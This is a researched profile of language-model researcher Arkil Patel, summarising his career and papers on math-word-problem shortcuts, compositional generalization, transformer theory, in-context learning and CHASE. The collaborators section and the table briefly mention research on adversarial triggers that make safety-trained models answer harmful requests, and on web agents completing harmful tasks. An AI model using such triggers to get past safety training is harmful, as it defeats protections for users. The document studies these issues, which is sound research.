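# Arkil Patel: research career from Microsoft Research India to doctoral work at Mila and McGill

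## Patel's career, collaborators and publication record

Arkil Patel is a machine learning researcher who studies the abilities and limits of language models. Patel spent two years at Microsoft Research India before starting a PhD in computer science in August 2022 at McGill University and Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, advised jointly by Siva Reddy and Dzmitry Bahdanau. Patel's papers include SVAMP, a set of school arithmetic problems that showed that the solvers of 2021 relied on shortcuts, and CHASE, a method for getting language models to write hard test questions. Patel also co-wrote SafeArena with eight others. It tests whether AI systems that browse the web will carry out harmful requests.

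### The models Patel studies

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). Given the text "The capital of France is", the network outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a good network puts most of the probability on "Paris". To produce longer text, a program picks a token from that distribution, adds it to the end and runs the network again. Training adjusts the network's weights, the many numbers that determine its output for a given input. Developers usually then train the model further to follow instructions.

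Several of Patel's early papers compare the transformer, the design current LLMs use, with older recurrent networks. For each position in a text, a transformer computes how relevant every other available position is, then takes an average of the information from those positions, weighted by relevance. A recurrent network processes the text one token at a time and carries forward a running summary of fixed size.

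Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The scores are easy to misread because a model can do well by using surface clues in the questions, without having the ability the designers meant to test.

The other term that recurs in Patel's work is in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task or a meaning from the prompt alone, with no change to its weights. A programmer can paste the documentation of an unfamiliar software library into the prompt, ask for a program that uses it, and often get one that works. Because the weights don't change, the next user has to paste the documentation in again. Training the model further on the new material would avoid this, but it is expensive.

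### From Goa to Microsoft Research India

Patel studied computer science at the Goa campus of the Birla Institute of Technology and Science, Pilani, from 2016 to 2020. Most of the dates up to 2024 come from Patel's own *Arkil CV*, dated April 2024. Their first paper, *VehicleChain* (2019), appeared while they were an undergraduate. It describes a scheme for transmitting vehicle data in a smart city using a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly. Patel's later papers are on other subjects. Patel was first author of *VehicleChain*, with Naigam Shah, Trupil Limbasiya and Debasis Das as co-authors.

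Patel turned to language models during an internship under Navin Goyal at Microsoft Research in Bangalore from June to December 2019. The work was partly on the theory of transformers and partly on semantic parsing, the translation of sentences into formal expressions such as database queries. The theoretical work probably contributed to Patel's first paper on transformers, written in 2020 with Goyal and Satwik Bhattamishra, who led it. The paper contains a simpler proof that transformers are Turing-complete, meaning that they can in principle carry out any computation a computer can.

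Patel returned to Goyal's group as a pre-doctoral research fellow from August 2020 to July 2022, and the work became more experimental. In *Are NLP Models really able to Solve Simple Math Word Problems?* (2021), Patel, Bhattamishra and Goyal argued that the solvers of the time relied on shallow heuristics, surface patterns in the data that yield correct answers without the reasoning the task is meant to test. Two 2022 papers studied compositional generalization, the ability to handle new combinations of parts learned separately. Patel led the first, and Ankur Sikarwar led the second with Patel and Goyal as co-authors.

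### The doctorate and the internship at AI2

The PhD was still under way in spring 2026, and there is no public sign that Patel has completed it. In March 2026, McGill NLP's *People*, the roster of the university's natural language processing group, listed Patel among current PhD students, whom the group lists separately from graduates. The entry gave a fall 2022 start, named both advisers, and listed "Generalization in LLMs, Reasoning using LLMs" as research interests. In May 2026, *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) still gave Mila and McGill as the lead affiliation. Patel's entry in Mila's online directory is mainly a list of papers and does not show whether the degree is finished.

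Patel spent most of their first full year in Montreal on in-context learning, starting two projects on it in January 2023. MAGNIFICo, with Reddy and Bahdanau as advisers, tested whether LLMs can learn new meanings for words and phrases. The other project, with Varun Kanade and Phil Blunsom, was a more mathematical study of which simple functions a transformer can learn from examples in its prompt. A third project began in May, when Patel went to Seattle for an internship at the Allen Institute for AI (AI2). Canada's Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council funded part of this period with a $17,500 Canada Graduate Scholarship, a master's-level award, though Patel was already enrolled in the PhD.

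The internship ran from May to August 2023 in AI2's AllenNLP team. Patel's adviser was Pradeep Dasigi, a senior research scientist who, according to Underline's *Pradeep Dasigi*, also works on AI2's language model, OLMo. Patel's CV lists the internship, and a footnote to Patel's name in *Evaluating In-Context Learning of Libraries for Code Generation* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2023) states that the work was done partly during an internship at AI2. Dasigi is the paper's last author.

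Earlier researchers had shown that large proprietary models could use an unfamiliar programming library after seeing worked examples in the prompt. Patel and colleagues asked whether the examples were necessary, and whether smaller, openly available models could do the same. They described a library of 20 functions, most of them for handling images, to five models in three ways: with worked examples, plain-language documentation, or source code. They then ran the programs the models wrote. OpenAI's GPT-4, the strongest of the five, did about as well with documentation or source code as with examples, while the other models generally did best with examples. The project continued until November 2023, three months after Patel left Seattle, and the paper appeared at a conference in 2024.

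Patel's CV, which stops in April 2024, lists internships only at Microsoft and AI2. Any later ones are undocumented. The page *Arkil Patel* on the site of ServiceNow AI Research, a business software company's research division, should not count as evidence that Patel worked there. It lists three of Patel's papers but gives no job title or dates, and the co-authors' affiliations are enough to explain it. Reddy co-authored all three papers, and both Reddy and Bahdanau gave ServiceNow Research as an affiliation on the library paper, where Patel gave only Mila and McGill.

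### Collaborators

Goyal, who advised Patel at Microsoft Research India, co-wrote four papers with him from 2020 to 2022. Bhattamishra, who was at the same laboratory in 2021, has collaborated with Patel for longer, on six papers between 2020 and 2024. Each led three of them. Two Oxford computer scientists joined this collaboration. Blunsom helped advise the 2021 project on compositional generalization, and Kanade joined for a late 2022 paper on why transformers favor simple functions. So Patel continued his earlier line of work for more than a year after moving to Montreal, alongside the new one.

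Reddy, an assistant professor at McGill, has co-authored eight of Patel's papers, more than anyone else. Bahdanau, the other adviser, has co-authored four, all with Reddy. These are the four papers Patel has led since starting the doctorate. The other four with Reddy are group projects that someone else led, mostly on safety or web agents, which are language models that operate a web browser to carry out a user's instruction.

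Nicholas Meade and Xing Han Lù, who worked on those group projects, are also PhD students of Reddy's. Meade, who works on bias and safety, led a study of adversarial triggers, which are token sequences, found by automated search, that make a safety-trained model answer a harmful request. Lù led AgentRewardBench, on how to judge whether a web agent has succeeded, and both co-authored SafeArena. Marius Mosbach, a postdoctoral researcher who joined Reddy in March 2024 and works on how language models adapt and generalize, co-authored the 2026 paper on proxy metrics, which are measurements that predict how a model will score on a task without running the task. Mosbach also took part in the group's large study of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, which is a language model trained to write a long chain of intermediate steps before its answer.

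### The papers

The table below combines Patel's bibliographies from dblp, the ACL Anthology and ML Anthology, and adds the 2026 paper. The last column matters because, in machine learning, the first author has usually done most of the work and the last is usually a supervisor. This is only a rough guide, and a place in the middle of a long list reveals little about a person's contribution.

CoNLL, NAACL, ACL and EMNLP are conferences on natural language processing, ICLR and ICML are conferences on machine learning, and TACL and TMLR are journals. A preprint is a paper that its authors post online before formal publication or without it. As of October 2025, dblp listed no conference or journal version of either of the two 2025 preprints.

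| Year | Paper | Venue | Question | Patel's place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | *VehicleChain* | IEEE SMC | How can a blockchain help to transmit vehicle data? | 1st of 4 |
| 2020 | *On the Computational Power of Transformers* | CoNLL | Which parts does a transformer need to be Turing-complete? | 2nd of 3 |
| 2021 | *Are NLP Models really able to Solve Simple Math Word Problems?* | NAACL | Do solvers of school arithmetic problems rely on shallow heuristics? | 1st of 3 |
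| 2022 | *Revisiting the Compositional Generalization Abilities of Neural Sequence Models* | ACL | Can standard networks handle new combinations if the training data change? | 1st of 4 |
| 2022 | *When Can Transformers Ground and Compose* | EMNLP | Can transformers follow new combinations of instructions in a grid world? | 2nd of 3 |
| 2023 | *Simplicity Bias in Transformers* | ACL | Do transformers favor simpler functions than recurrent networks do? | 2nd of 4 |
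| 2023 | *MAGNIFICo* | EMNLP | Can LLMs learn a new meaning from the prompt? | 1st of 4 |
| 2024 | *Understanding In-Context Learning in Transformers and LLMs* | ICLR | Which functions can models learn from examples in the prompt? | 2nd of 4 |
| 2024 | *Evaluating In-Context Learning of Libraries for Code Generation* | NAACL | Can LLMs use a new library without worked examples? | 1st of 4 |
| 2025 | *How to Get Your LLM to Generate Challenging Problems for Evaluation* (CHASE) | preprint | Can LLMs write hard and correct test problems? | 1st of 3 |
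| 2025 | *SafeArena* | ICML | How often do web agents complete harmful tasks? | 5th of 9 |
| 2025 | *AgentRewardBench* | preprint | Can LLMs judge whether a web agent succeeded? | 4th of 10 |
| 2025 | *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* | TACL | Do triggers found on one model work on others? | 2nd of 3 |
| 2026 | *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* | TMLR | How does a reasoning model's chain of steps behave? | 2nd of 17 |
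| 2026 | *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* | preprint | Can a cheap measurement predict how models will rank? | 1st of 4 |

Excluding *VehicleChain*, Patel is first author of six of the fourteen papers and second author of six more. The trigger paper is easy to count twice because Meade, Patel and Reddy first posted it in April 2024 under a different title, *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*.

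*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a benchmark of very difficult questions written by a very large group of contributors, is a possible sixteenth entry. Patel's profile on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models, data and papers, listed it among eight papers in May 2026, but dblp's record for Patel does not include it. The table omits the paper because the profile is weak evidence and doesn't show what Patel contributed.

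### Statements outside the papers

Patel has published little in their own voice. The most substantial piece is a blog post on their personal site about the 2026 paper, where Patel goes through the results on proxy metrics one by one, using "we" for the whole team. Patel also submitted the paper to Hugging Face. In a two-sentence comment there, Patel essentially complains that cross-entropy loss, the standard measure of how well a model predicts text, is a poor guide to performance on actual tasks, especially reasoning, and says that the team has something better.

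In a short self-description from 2024, included in the CV, Patel described the doctoral work as "evaluating the abilities and limitations of Large Language Models" and trying to understand why transformers generalize as well as they do. Patel has an account on X, but no research threads by Patel have been found, nor any interviews. The CV marks four papers as oral presentations at conferences but doesn't name the speaker, and the 2021 paper by Patel and colleagues on arithmetic problems has an accompanying conference video.

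## Early work on whether models solve problems or exploit patterns

Around 2020, many researchers considered simple arithmetic word problems nearly solved. The best programs got about 80% of them right on the standard English benchmarks, and researchers were turning to harder problems with several unknowns. Patel and colleagues argued in 2021 that it was too early to consider the simple problems solved, because a program could get most of them right without using the question.

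### Word problems without the question

The solvers in the 2021 study turn a problem into an arithmetic expression, such as 8 − 3. A program then evaluates the expression, and the answer counts as correct if it matches the answer key. The strongest solver, Graph2Tree, scored 88.7% on MAWPS, which has 2,373 problems, and 82.2% on ASDiv-A, which has 1,218 problems, mostly for grade four or below.

Each problem consists of a short narrative followed by a question. Patel and colleagues trained the solvers on full problems but deleted the question from every test problem. Graph2Tree still answered 77.7% of MAWPS and 64.4% of ASDiv-A correctly. A transformer they tested separately did slightly better on MAWPS, at 79.4%.

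They also built a solver that cannot use word order. It processes each word separately, so "Jack gave Mary" and "Mary gave Jack" are equivalent inputs. With the question included in its input, the solver scored 77.9% and 51.2%.

| Solver and test | MAWPS | ASDiv-A |
|---|---|---|
| Graph2Tree, full problem | 88.7% | 82.2% |
| Graph2Tree, question removed | 77.7% | 64.4% |
| Solver blind to word order, full problem | 77.9% | 51.2% |
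| Always the most common form of equation | 17.7% | 21.2% |

The word-order-blind solver usually relied on a single word. In one problem, John delivers 3 letters to every house and visits 8 houses. The solver relied on "every" and correctly multiplied 3 by 8. In a reworded version, John delivers 24 letters in all and the question is how many houses he visits. The solver relied on "every" again and wrongly multiplied 3 by 24 to get 72.

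The question-removal test shows that the narratives in these benchmarks contain strong clues to the equation, so a high score is poor evidence that a solver understands the question. It also shows that solvers learn to use these clues in ordinary training, since they were not trained on problems without questions.

The solvers' success without the question does not prove that they ignore it when they have it, and other results in the same study suggest that they don't. Patel and colleagues labeled a problem "easy" if the solver got it right without the question and "hard" if it didn't. With the question restored, Graph2Tree solved 92.8% of the easy problems in ASDiv-A and 63.3% of the hard ones. It therefore solved most of the hard problems only when it had the question. Still, the easy problems account for roughly 60 percentage points of its 82% overall accuracy.

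A solver that answers correctly without seeing the question may still be able to reason. A child who reads only that Jack had 8 pens and gave 3 away would probably guess 8 − 3 too. Correct answers are harder to explain this way when other parts of the text are deleted. In *Explaining Math Word Problem Solvers*, Newcomb and Kalita (2022) tested one of the simpler solvers from the 2021 study on problems with all nouns and verbs removed. Its accuracy fell from 85.7% to 55.3% on MAWPS and from 71.6% to 51.9% on ASDiv-A. One of the altered problems contains little more than two numbers and the words "with", "away" and "how many". A solver that gets such problems right is probably reacting to words like "away", since it can't be following who did what.

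### SVAMP

Patel and colleagues then wrote a new test, SVAMP, in which these shortcuts would mostly fail. They chose 100 varied seed problems from ASDiv-A, covering addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, and rewrote each by hand in several ways. The rewrites fall into three kinds, which they illustrated with a problem about Jack's pens.

| Version | Text | Correct expression |
|---|---|---|
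| Original | Jack has 8 pens and Mary has 5. Jack gives Mary 3. How many does Jack have now? | 8 − 3 = 5 |
| Question sensitivity | Same story, but the question is how many Mary has | 5 + 3 = 8 |
| Reasoning ability | Mary gives Jack 3 pens instead | 8 + 3 = 11 |
| Structural invariance | Same story and question, but the gift comes before the starting amounts | 8 − 3 = 5 |

A solver that has learned to subtract the last number from the first gets the original right and all three variations wrong. Other variations add an irrelevant number, or give the original answer and make one of the original numbers the unknown.

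This produced 1,098 problems. The authors discarded 98 that needed more than two operations, so that none would be unfairly hard, and had a volunteer check the other 1,000 for grammar and logic. Unlike some designers of difficult tests, they did not pick problems because a particular solver had failed on them, so their selection did not guarantee the low scores that followed.

After training on both older benchmarks, Graph2Tree scored 43.8% on SVAMP, and the other two main solvers scored 41.0% and 40.3%. The solver that ignored word order scored 18.3%, not far above the 11.7% that comes from always giving the most common form of equation. Extra numbers caused much of the difficulty. Graph2Tree solved 78.3% of the SVAMP problems with two numbers but only 25.4% of those with three, where a solver often has to work out which numbers matter.

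Some of the drop occurred because the models hadn't been trained on such variations. When Patel and his coauthors added SVAMP problems to the training data and tested on variations of other seed problems, the best score rose to about 65%, still well below the 82.2% on ASDiv-A. SVAMP also still allows some shortcuts, since Graph2Tree answered 30.8% of its problems correctly with the questions deleted.

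In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) reported that leading models had since passed 90% accuracy on SVAMP and that many of the remaining "errors" were faults in the test. In a random sample of 300 SVAMP problems, they judged 27 to be badly written and found wrong answers in the key for 3 more. These faulty problems made up 10% of the sample, more than the error rate of the leading models. One mislabeled problem states that there are 14 bags of cookies and then asks how many bags there are, but the answer key gives 2, the number of cookies in each bag.

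So SVAMP is no longer useful for ranking strong models, and a model that scores 93% on the original version may be as good as one that scores 96%. SVAMP is still hard for very small models. In *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), two language models with 125 million and 350 million weights reached 44.3% and 46.6% after training with a new method. Those scores are close to the best of 2021, and the best version of Graph2Tree was a similar size, with 143 million weights.

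### SCAN and the verb that appears only once

The 2021 study found that benchmarks had overestimated models' abilities, while Patel's 2022 study found that SCAN, a test of compositional generalization, had underestimated them.

In *Generalization without Systematicity* (2018), Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni introduced SCAN, a test in which a model translates commands into sequences of actions, so that "walk twice" becomes WALK WALK. They illustrated the ability it tests with an invented verb, "dax". A person who learns what it means immediately understands "dax twice". Patel's study used a one-shot version of the test. The training data contain thousands of commands that combine the verbs "walk", "run" and "look" with words such as "twice" and "left". A fourth verb, "jump", appears only by itself, with the translation JUMP. The model must then translate 7,706 new commands that combine "jump"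 with other words, such as "jump twice".

Standard networks got almost none of these right. Many researchers concluded that the networks lacked the necessary inductive bias, meaning a tendency to prefer some rules over others that fit the training data equally well. Several groups designed specialized networks to have this bias.

Patel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Compositional Generalization Abilities of Neural Sequence Models*, kept the standard networks and changed the training data. They added new verbs, such as "swim" and "clap", which have their own actions and combine with other words exactly as "walk" does. They removed some of the original examples so that the training set did not grow. "Jump" still appeared only by itself in training, and the test commands stayed the same.

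As the number of verbs increased, accuracy rose from near zero to near perfect for both transformers and LSTMs, a common kind of recurrent network. In another version of the test, 100 verbs appeared in combinations and ten, including "jump", appeared only alone. The best transformer translated 94.5% of the 77,060 test commands correctly.

The likely explanation is that a network can handle three verbs by memorizing how each one behaves, whereas with many verbs a general rule is easier to learn. In support of this, Patel and his co-authors found that the network's internal representation of "jump" moved closer to those of the other verbs as they added more verbs. But the networks still failed when most of the new verbs appeared in only one or a few combinations.

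In the main experiments, neither "jump" nor the action JUMP ever appeared in a combination during training, so the new training data probably did not give the answer away. Another experiment showed what happens when the data does give it away. It changed the meaning of "jump" to WALK, an action that already appeared in many combinations, and a transformer did almost perfectly on the original three verbs.

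They concluded that earlier work had underestimated standard networks, which could extend a rule to a new verb if they had seen enough other verbs follow it. They accepted that the specialized networks have a stronger inductive bias, since those can generalize from three verbs. Earlier experiments had also found that people can generalize in this way from very few examples. *Data Factors for Better Compositional Generalization* (2023) replicated the result and found the same pattern in several other tests.

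The two studies suggest that researchers had misjudged models in opposite directions. They overestimated solvers on MAWPS and ASDiv-A, where the test problems shared accidental patterns with the training problems, so a solver could score well by learning those patterns. They underestimated networks on SCAN, where the training data had too little variety to favor learning a general rule. In both cases, they attributed the score to the model, though much of it came from the data.

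### Commands in a grid world

A second 2022 study, *When Can Transformers Ground and Compose* (Sikarwar, Patel and Goyal), dealt with commands that refer to a visible scene. It mainly used ReaSCAN, a benchmark in which a model receives a six-by-six grid of colored shapes and an instruction such as "walk to the small red square", and must output the moves. The test scenes and commands contain combinations that the designers kept out of the training data, such as red squares as targets.

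A transformer with a few modifications averaged 82.2% on these tests, compared with 69.9% for the best earlier model. Almost all the difficulty was in finding the target square, since the model scored 99.9% when given its location.

The model's worst result, 27.3%, was on commands with nested descriptions, such as a square in the same row as a cylinder that is in the same column as a circle. Sikarwar and colleagues showed that this test was unfair because "that is" and "and" played the same role in the training data, so a model could not learn that a second "that is" refers to the cylinder and not to the square. The model treated it as "and", which was consistent with its training data. When they included nested commands in training and tested on commands with one more level of nesting, accuracy was 85.6%.

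To see how a transformer combines properties, Sikarwar and colleagues designed a simpler task called RefEx, in which the model only has to find the object that a phrase describes. Transformers normally have several layers, each with several attention heads. Each head computes its own set of relevance weights. They found that a single layer with a single head was enough to find objects by color, shape and relative size, with 100% accuracy even on combinations missing from training.

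They also worked out how the model did this. For the phrase "red cylinder", it raises a grid square's score if the object there is red and raises it again if the object is a cylinder, then picks the square with the highest score. Because color and shape contribute separately, the model doesn't need to have seen that pairing before. Phrases that relate one object to another, such as an object of the same color as a second object, needed two layers. The result may not carry over to photographs, because in RefEx the model receives each object's color, shape and size as separate, clearly marked inputs.

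### What transformers can compute in principle

Patel's first paper on transformers was about what they could compute with ideal weights, whereas the studies so far concern what models learn from particular data. A Turing machine is a simple imaginary computer that can carry out any algorithm by reading and writing symbols on an endless tape according to fixed rules. A type of network is Turing-complete if, for every Turing machine, some network of that type produces the same results.

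Other researchers had already proved in 2019 that transformers are Turing-complete. Bhattamishra, Patel and Goyal (2020), in *On the Computational Power of Transformers and its Implications in Sequence Modeling*, gave a simpler proof. Recurrent networks were known to be Turing-complete since 1992, so they only had to show that a transformer can imitate any recurrent network. In the proof, the transformer's latest output contains the recurrent network's running summary, attention fetches the next symbol, and another part of the transformer computes the new summary.

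The proof also showed which parts of a transformer this needs. One is a residual connection around the attention step that looks up the input text. This connection adds the step's input back to its output, and without it the model loses track of what it has already computed. The researchers checked this by giving small transformers a number and training them to output the next five. The complete model scored 100 out of 100. The model without the connection scored 0, and when given 42 it output 27 five times.

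The proof assumes arbitrary precision, meaning that the network can store numbers with any number of digits. This lets a network of fixed size stand in for an endless tape. Real models round their numbers to a fixed number of digits, a case the paper leaves to future work. The proof also shows only that suitable weights exist, not that training would find them.

Later researchers have worked out much of what realistic models can compute. Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) summarized this work in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* and noted that most of the positive results apply only to inputs up to some maximum length, with a different transformer for each maximum. They then proved that no single transformer with fixed precision is Turing-complete on inputs of unlimited length, even if it writes out intermediate steps. Such a transformer can't even evaluate arithmetic expressions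 of unlimited length. Roughly, this is because rounding eventually makes different long inputs look the same to the model. But they also proved that the limit disappears if the transformer works in a loop with an external memory and simple tools, as current AI agents do.

### Which functions transformers favor

Transformers do better than recurrent networks in practice, even though both are Turing-complete. Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, looked for an explanation in the kinds of function each network tends to learn.

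A Boolean function takes a string of zeros and ones and returns one of two answers. Its sensitivity at an input is the number of bits that would change the answer if flipped individually. Its average sensitivity is the mean of this number over all possible inputs. Dividing that average by the length of the input gives the probability that flipping a random bit of a random input changes the answer.

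For three-bit inputs, the majority function returns 1 if at least two bits are 1. At 111, no single flip changes the answer, so the sensitivity is 0. At 110, flipping either of the first two bits changes the answer but flipping the third doesn't, so the sensitivity is 2. The inputs 000 and 111 have sensitivity 0 and the other six have sensitivity 2, so the average over all eight is 1.5. Parity, which depends on whether the number of ones is odd or even, has the highest possible sensitivity because every flip changes the answer.

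| Function of three bits | Sensitivity at 111 | Sensitivity at 110 | Average | Average divided by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the first bit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Majority | 0 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Parity | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

Bhattamishra and colleagues found that transformers tend toward low sensitivity even before training. When they filled networks with random weights from a wide range, the transformers mostly computed functions of very low sensitivity, much more so than the LSTMs. The gap was smaller with the usual starting weights. When they trained both kinds of network on randomly labeled strings until the networks made no errors, the transformers learned functions of lower sensitivity.

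The contrast was clearest for parity on 40-bit strings. When the answer depended on all 40 bits, LSTMs learned the function easily and transformers struggled. When it depended on only four bits, which makes the sensitivity at most 0.1, transformers learned the function, even with 5% to 20% of the training labels wrong. The LSTMs memorized the training data perfectly but did little better than chance on new strings.

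A preference for simple functions would help whenever the true rule is simple. It might also lead a model to learn a shortcut like the ones in the word problems, if the shortcut is simpler than the real solution, but Patel and his coauthors did not test this. They did not claim that the preference explains the result on four-bit parity, and they reported two findings that count against its importance. Transformers had no advantage on similar tasks with strings of varying length, and on two sets of real movie reviews they did not consistently learn less sensitive functions than LSTMs.

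## Measuring what language models learn from a prompt and how well they reason

In the SCAN experiments of 2022, a network had to learn a new verb from its training data. LLMs can also learn a new word from the prompt, and Patel's first projects in Montreal measured how well they do this. The strongest model tested was GPT-4, from 2023, so those results are now mostly of historical interest. As models improved, the old tests became too easy, and good new ones are expensive to write and run. Patel's later projects address this problem.

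### New meanings for words

*MAGNIFICo* (Patel, Bhattamishra and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a model can use a word in a sense that only the prompt explains. The model must translate a question into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. In one example, "baseline" means the minimum, and the question asks for the name, latitude and city of "the station with the baseline latitude". A correct query sorts the stations by latitude and returns the first one. Scoring is easy because a program can run the query and compare the result with the right answer.

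The team defined 24 new meanings and produced 1,523 distinct questions, mostly by adapting an existing benchmark. Each question also has a plain version that states the meaning outright, such as "the lowest latitude". To separate learning the new word from general skill at SQL, the team divides a model's accuracy on questions with the new word by its accuracy on the plain versions, and caps the score at 100%. For example, a model that answers 45% of the questions with the new word and 60% of the plain versions correctly scores 75%.

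Most of the 11 models in the main experiments could learn a meaning from a one-line description. Larger models and those with extra training to follow instructions did better. All the models did well when the prompt included five worked examples. In a harder version, the definition came up briefly in a conversation of at least 2,000 tokens. The team tested GPT-3.5 and StarCoder, an open model trained mainly on code, on this version using eight of the meanings.

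| Where the definition appears | StarCoder, ordinary word | StarCoder, made-up word | GPT-3.5, ordinary word | GPT-3.5, made-up word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-line description | 79.4% | 80.7% | 91.5% | 86.0% |
| Long conversation | 68.9% | 80.6% | 84.9% | 87.6% |

Across the full set of single-word questions, scores tended to be lower with a random string of letters than with a plausible word like "baseline", and lower still with a real word that had a contrary meaning. In the conversation tests, however, scores were higher with made-up words. Patel and colleagues suggested that a familiar word looks normal in a conversation, so the models may make little use of its definition. Both models also did better when the definition came near the end of the prompt.

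The models failed most clearly on 94 questions that used two new meanings at once. GPT-3.5 did best, well ahead of StarCoder, and the other models got almost nothing right. The researchers acknowledged that this set was small. They also warned that the weaker models' scores were noisy throughout, because those models often failed the plain questions too.

### Unfamiliar libraries, languages and functions

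The code-library study that Patel began at AI2 addressed a similar question about whole sets of functions. In one of its four tasks, a model answers a question about an image by writing a program that calls the library. The scores on this task show how far ahead GPT-4 was when the prompt contained no worked examples.

| Model | Worked examples | Descriptions | Source code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 51.1% | 52.5% | 49.1% |
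| GPT-3.5 | 51.4% | 36.8% | 44.0% |
| CodeLlama | 37.4% | 33.6% | 40.9% |
| Llama-2 | 35.8% | 24.7% | 6.9% |
| StarCoder | 32.5% | 5.3% | 27.3% |

Llama-2, trained mostly on ordinary text, got much more from descriptions than from source code, while the reverse was true of StarCoder, which was trained mostly on code. The best way to explain a library to a small model therefore depended on the model's training data.

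Patel and colleagues replaced the function names with synonyms or random strings to check whether models did well because they had already seen the library in training. GPT-4 lost less than five points on the image questions when it worked from descriptions. On a task that involved labeling objects in images, GPT-3.5's score fell from 42.2 to 26.3 with synonyms and to 24.0 with random strings. Because even synonyms lowered its score, GPT-3.5 was probably relying partly on memory.

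The models also struggled to use a supplied function when they could already solve the problem another way. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 both solved fewer programming-contest problems when the prompt required particular functions. GPT-4 used those functions in 83% to 90% of its programs, but GPT-3.5 used them in only 19% to 27%.

The most demanding test used Isabelle, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. GPT-4 proved 39.3% of 140 algebra problems when given eight example proofs, and 15.0% when given only a description of the language's 12 relevant keywords. The second score fell to 7.9%, or 11 problems, when random strings replaced the keywords. This is weak, but GPT-4 could hardly have memorized the altered language. The researchers tested only one library or language in each scenario, so the results may not apply to others.

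Renaming makes memory a less likely explanation but can't exclude it. *Understanding In-Context Learning in Transformers and LLMs by Learning to Learn Discrete Functions* (Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues, 2023) avoided the problem by drawing functions at random from a huge set. It built on *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022), which showed that a transformer trained for the purpose can learn a linear function from examples in its prompt about as well as the standard statistical method. In the 2023 study, each prompt listed strings of zeros and ones with a Boolean function's answers, followed by a string for the model to label. Transformers trained on such prompts scored 100% on conjunctions, which return 1 only if certain bits have certain values, and 91.5% on majority. On parity they did little better than guessing, even when only two of ten bits mattered, although an ordinary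 neural network trained on the same number of examples learned that function perfectly. The transformers learned such parities when both their training and test prompts began with a teaching sequence, a short list of examples that only one function in the class fits. The team also tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama-2 on conjunctions and majority without training them for the task. On strings of up to seven bits, all three at least matched the nearest-neighbor method, which copies the answer of the most similar earlier string. This is good evidence that LLMs learn from the examples themselves, but nearest neighbor is a weak baseline. It scored 81% on 28-bit conjunctions, where the trained transformer scored 100%.

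### CHASE

By 2024, leading models scored above 90% on GSM8K, a popular set of school math problems. Having people write harder problems is slow and expensive, and it is impractical for tasks that involve thousands of words of source material. *How to Get Your LLM to Generate Challenging Problems for Evaluation* (Patel, Reddy and Bahdanau, 2025) introduced CHASE, a method that uses language models to write the problems instead.

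The obvious approach is to ask a model for a hard problem and then for its solution. But if the model can solve the problem, the problem isn't hard for that model, and if it can't, the answer key is wrong. CHASE starts from a simple problem with a known answer and makes it harder in small steps that other models can check. For math, it works like this:

1. Take a simple problem from GSM8K or from SVAMP, Patel's 2021 test. Suppose the answer is that Jack has 4 pens.
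2. Ask a generator model for a continuation that relies on this answer without stating it, such as "Jill has thrice as many pens as Jack has now". The new question is how many pens Jill has, and the answer is 12.
3. Ask two other models to solve the new step by itself. If either gets a different answer, discard the step and try again.
4. Join the two texts, keep only the new question, and repeat.

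The finished math problems have an average depth of 3.5 steps. The researchers used the same two ideas, hiding parts of the solution and checking each part separately, to build tests for document questions and code. For document questions, the generator writes a question, such as how a tenant can refuse a rent increase, and an answer with several points. It then spreads those points over several documents and adds other documents that answer similar questions, such as how to raise the rent on a sublet. A second model checks that the documents contain every point of the answer and nothing else relevant. For code, the model being tested must write a function using a few helper functions hidden among 100 irrelevant ones. The researchers kept a problem only if its reference solution ran and passed an automatically written test.

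They tested 15 models from 2024. Gemini 1.5 Pro had all the best scores, roughly 40% to 60%, and several smaller models scored close to zero on code.

| Domain | Problems | Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document questions | 671 | 63.2% | 55.3% | 36.1% |
| Code | 500 | 38.2% | 24.6% | 22.4% |
| School math | 500 | 65.4% | 59.8% | 64.2% |

On the math problems, the two checking models, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B, had answered every added step correctly on its own, yet they solved only 56.6% and 53.4% of the finished problems. They often failed to carry the results through the whole chain of steps.

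Scores also fell steadily when Patel and colleagues padded the document and code problems with more irrelevant material. In some cases they dropped by up to 70% once the context passed 50,000 tokens, even though most of these models could accept more than twice that much text.

### Whether models can fairly test models

The team reviewed 100 problems from each domain by hand and found errors in 6 of the document questions, 3 of the code problems and 7 of the math problems. They considered these error rates acceptable because the method is repeatable and cheap, at about $290 in fees for all three sets. Researchers can therefore make a new set whenever they suspect that models have trained on the old one. The team acknowledged that some of the unchecked problems are probably ambiguous or have wrong answers, and that some of the wording is unnatural.

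The best evidence for CHASE is a comparison with simpler prompting. When a model rewrote GSM8K problems to be more complex without the CHASE steps, 34 of 100 had errors. The problems were also easier than those made with CHASE, with three leading models scoring between 82.5% and 88.9%.

The low scores on CHASE partly reflect how the team selected its problems. Unlike SVAMP, CHASE favors problems that GPT-4o-mini got wrong. The team discarded about half of the document and code problems that GPT-4o-mini solved, and about 75% of the math problems it solved. This lowers every model's score, GPT-4o-mini's most of all. The comparison with simpler prompting still holds because the team discarded problems there in the same proportion.

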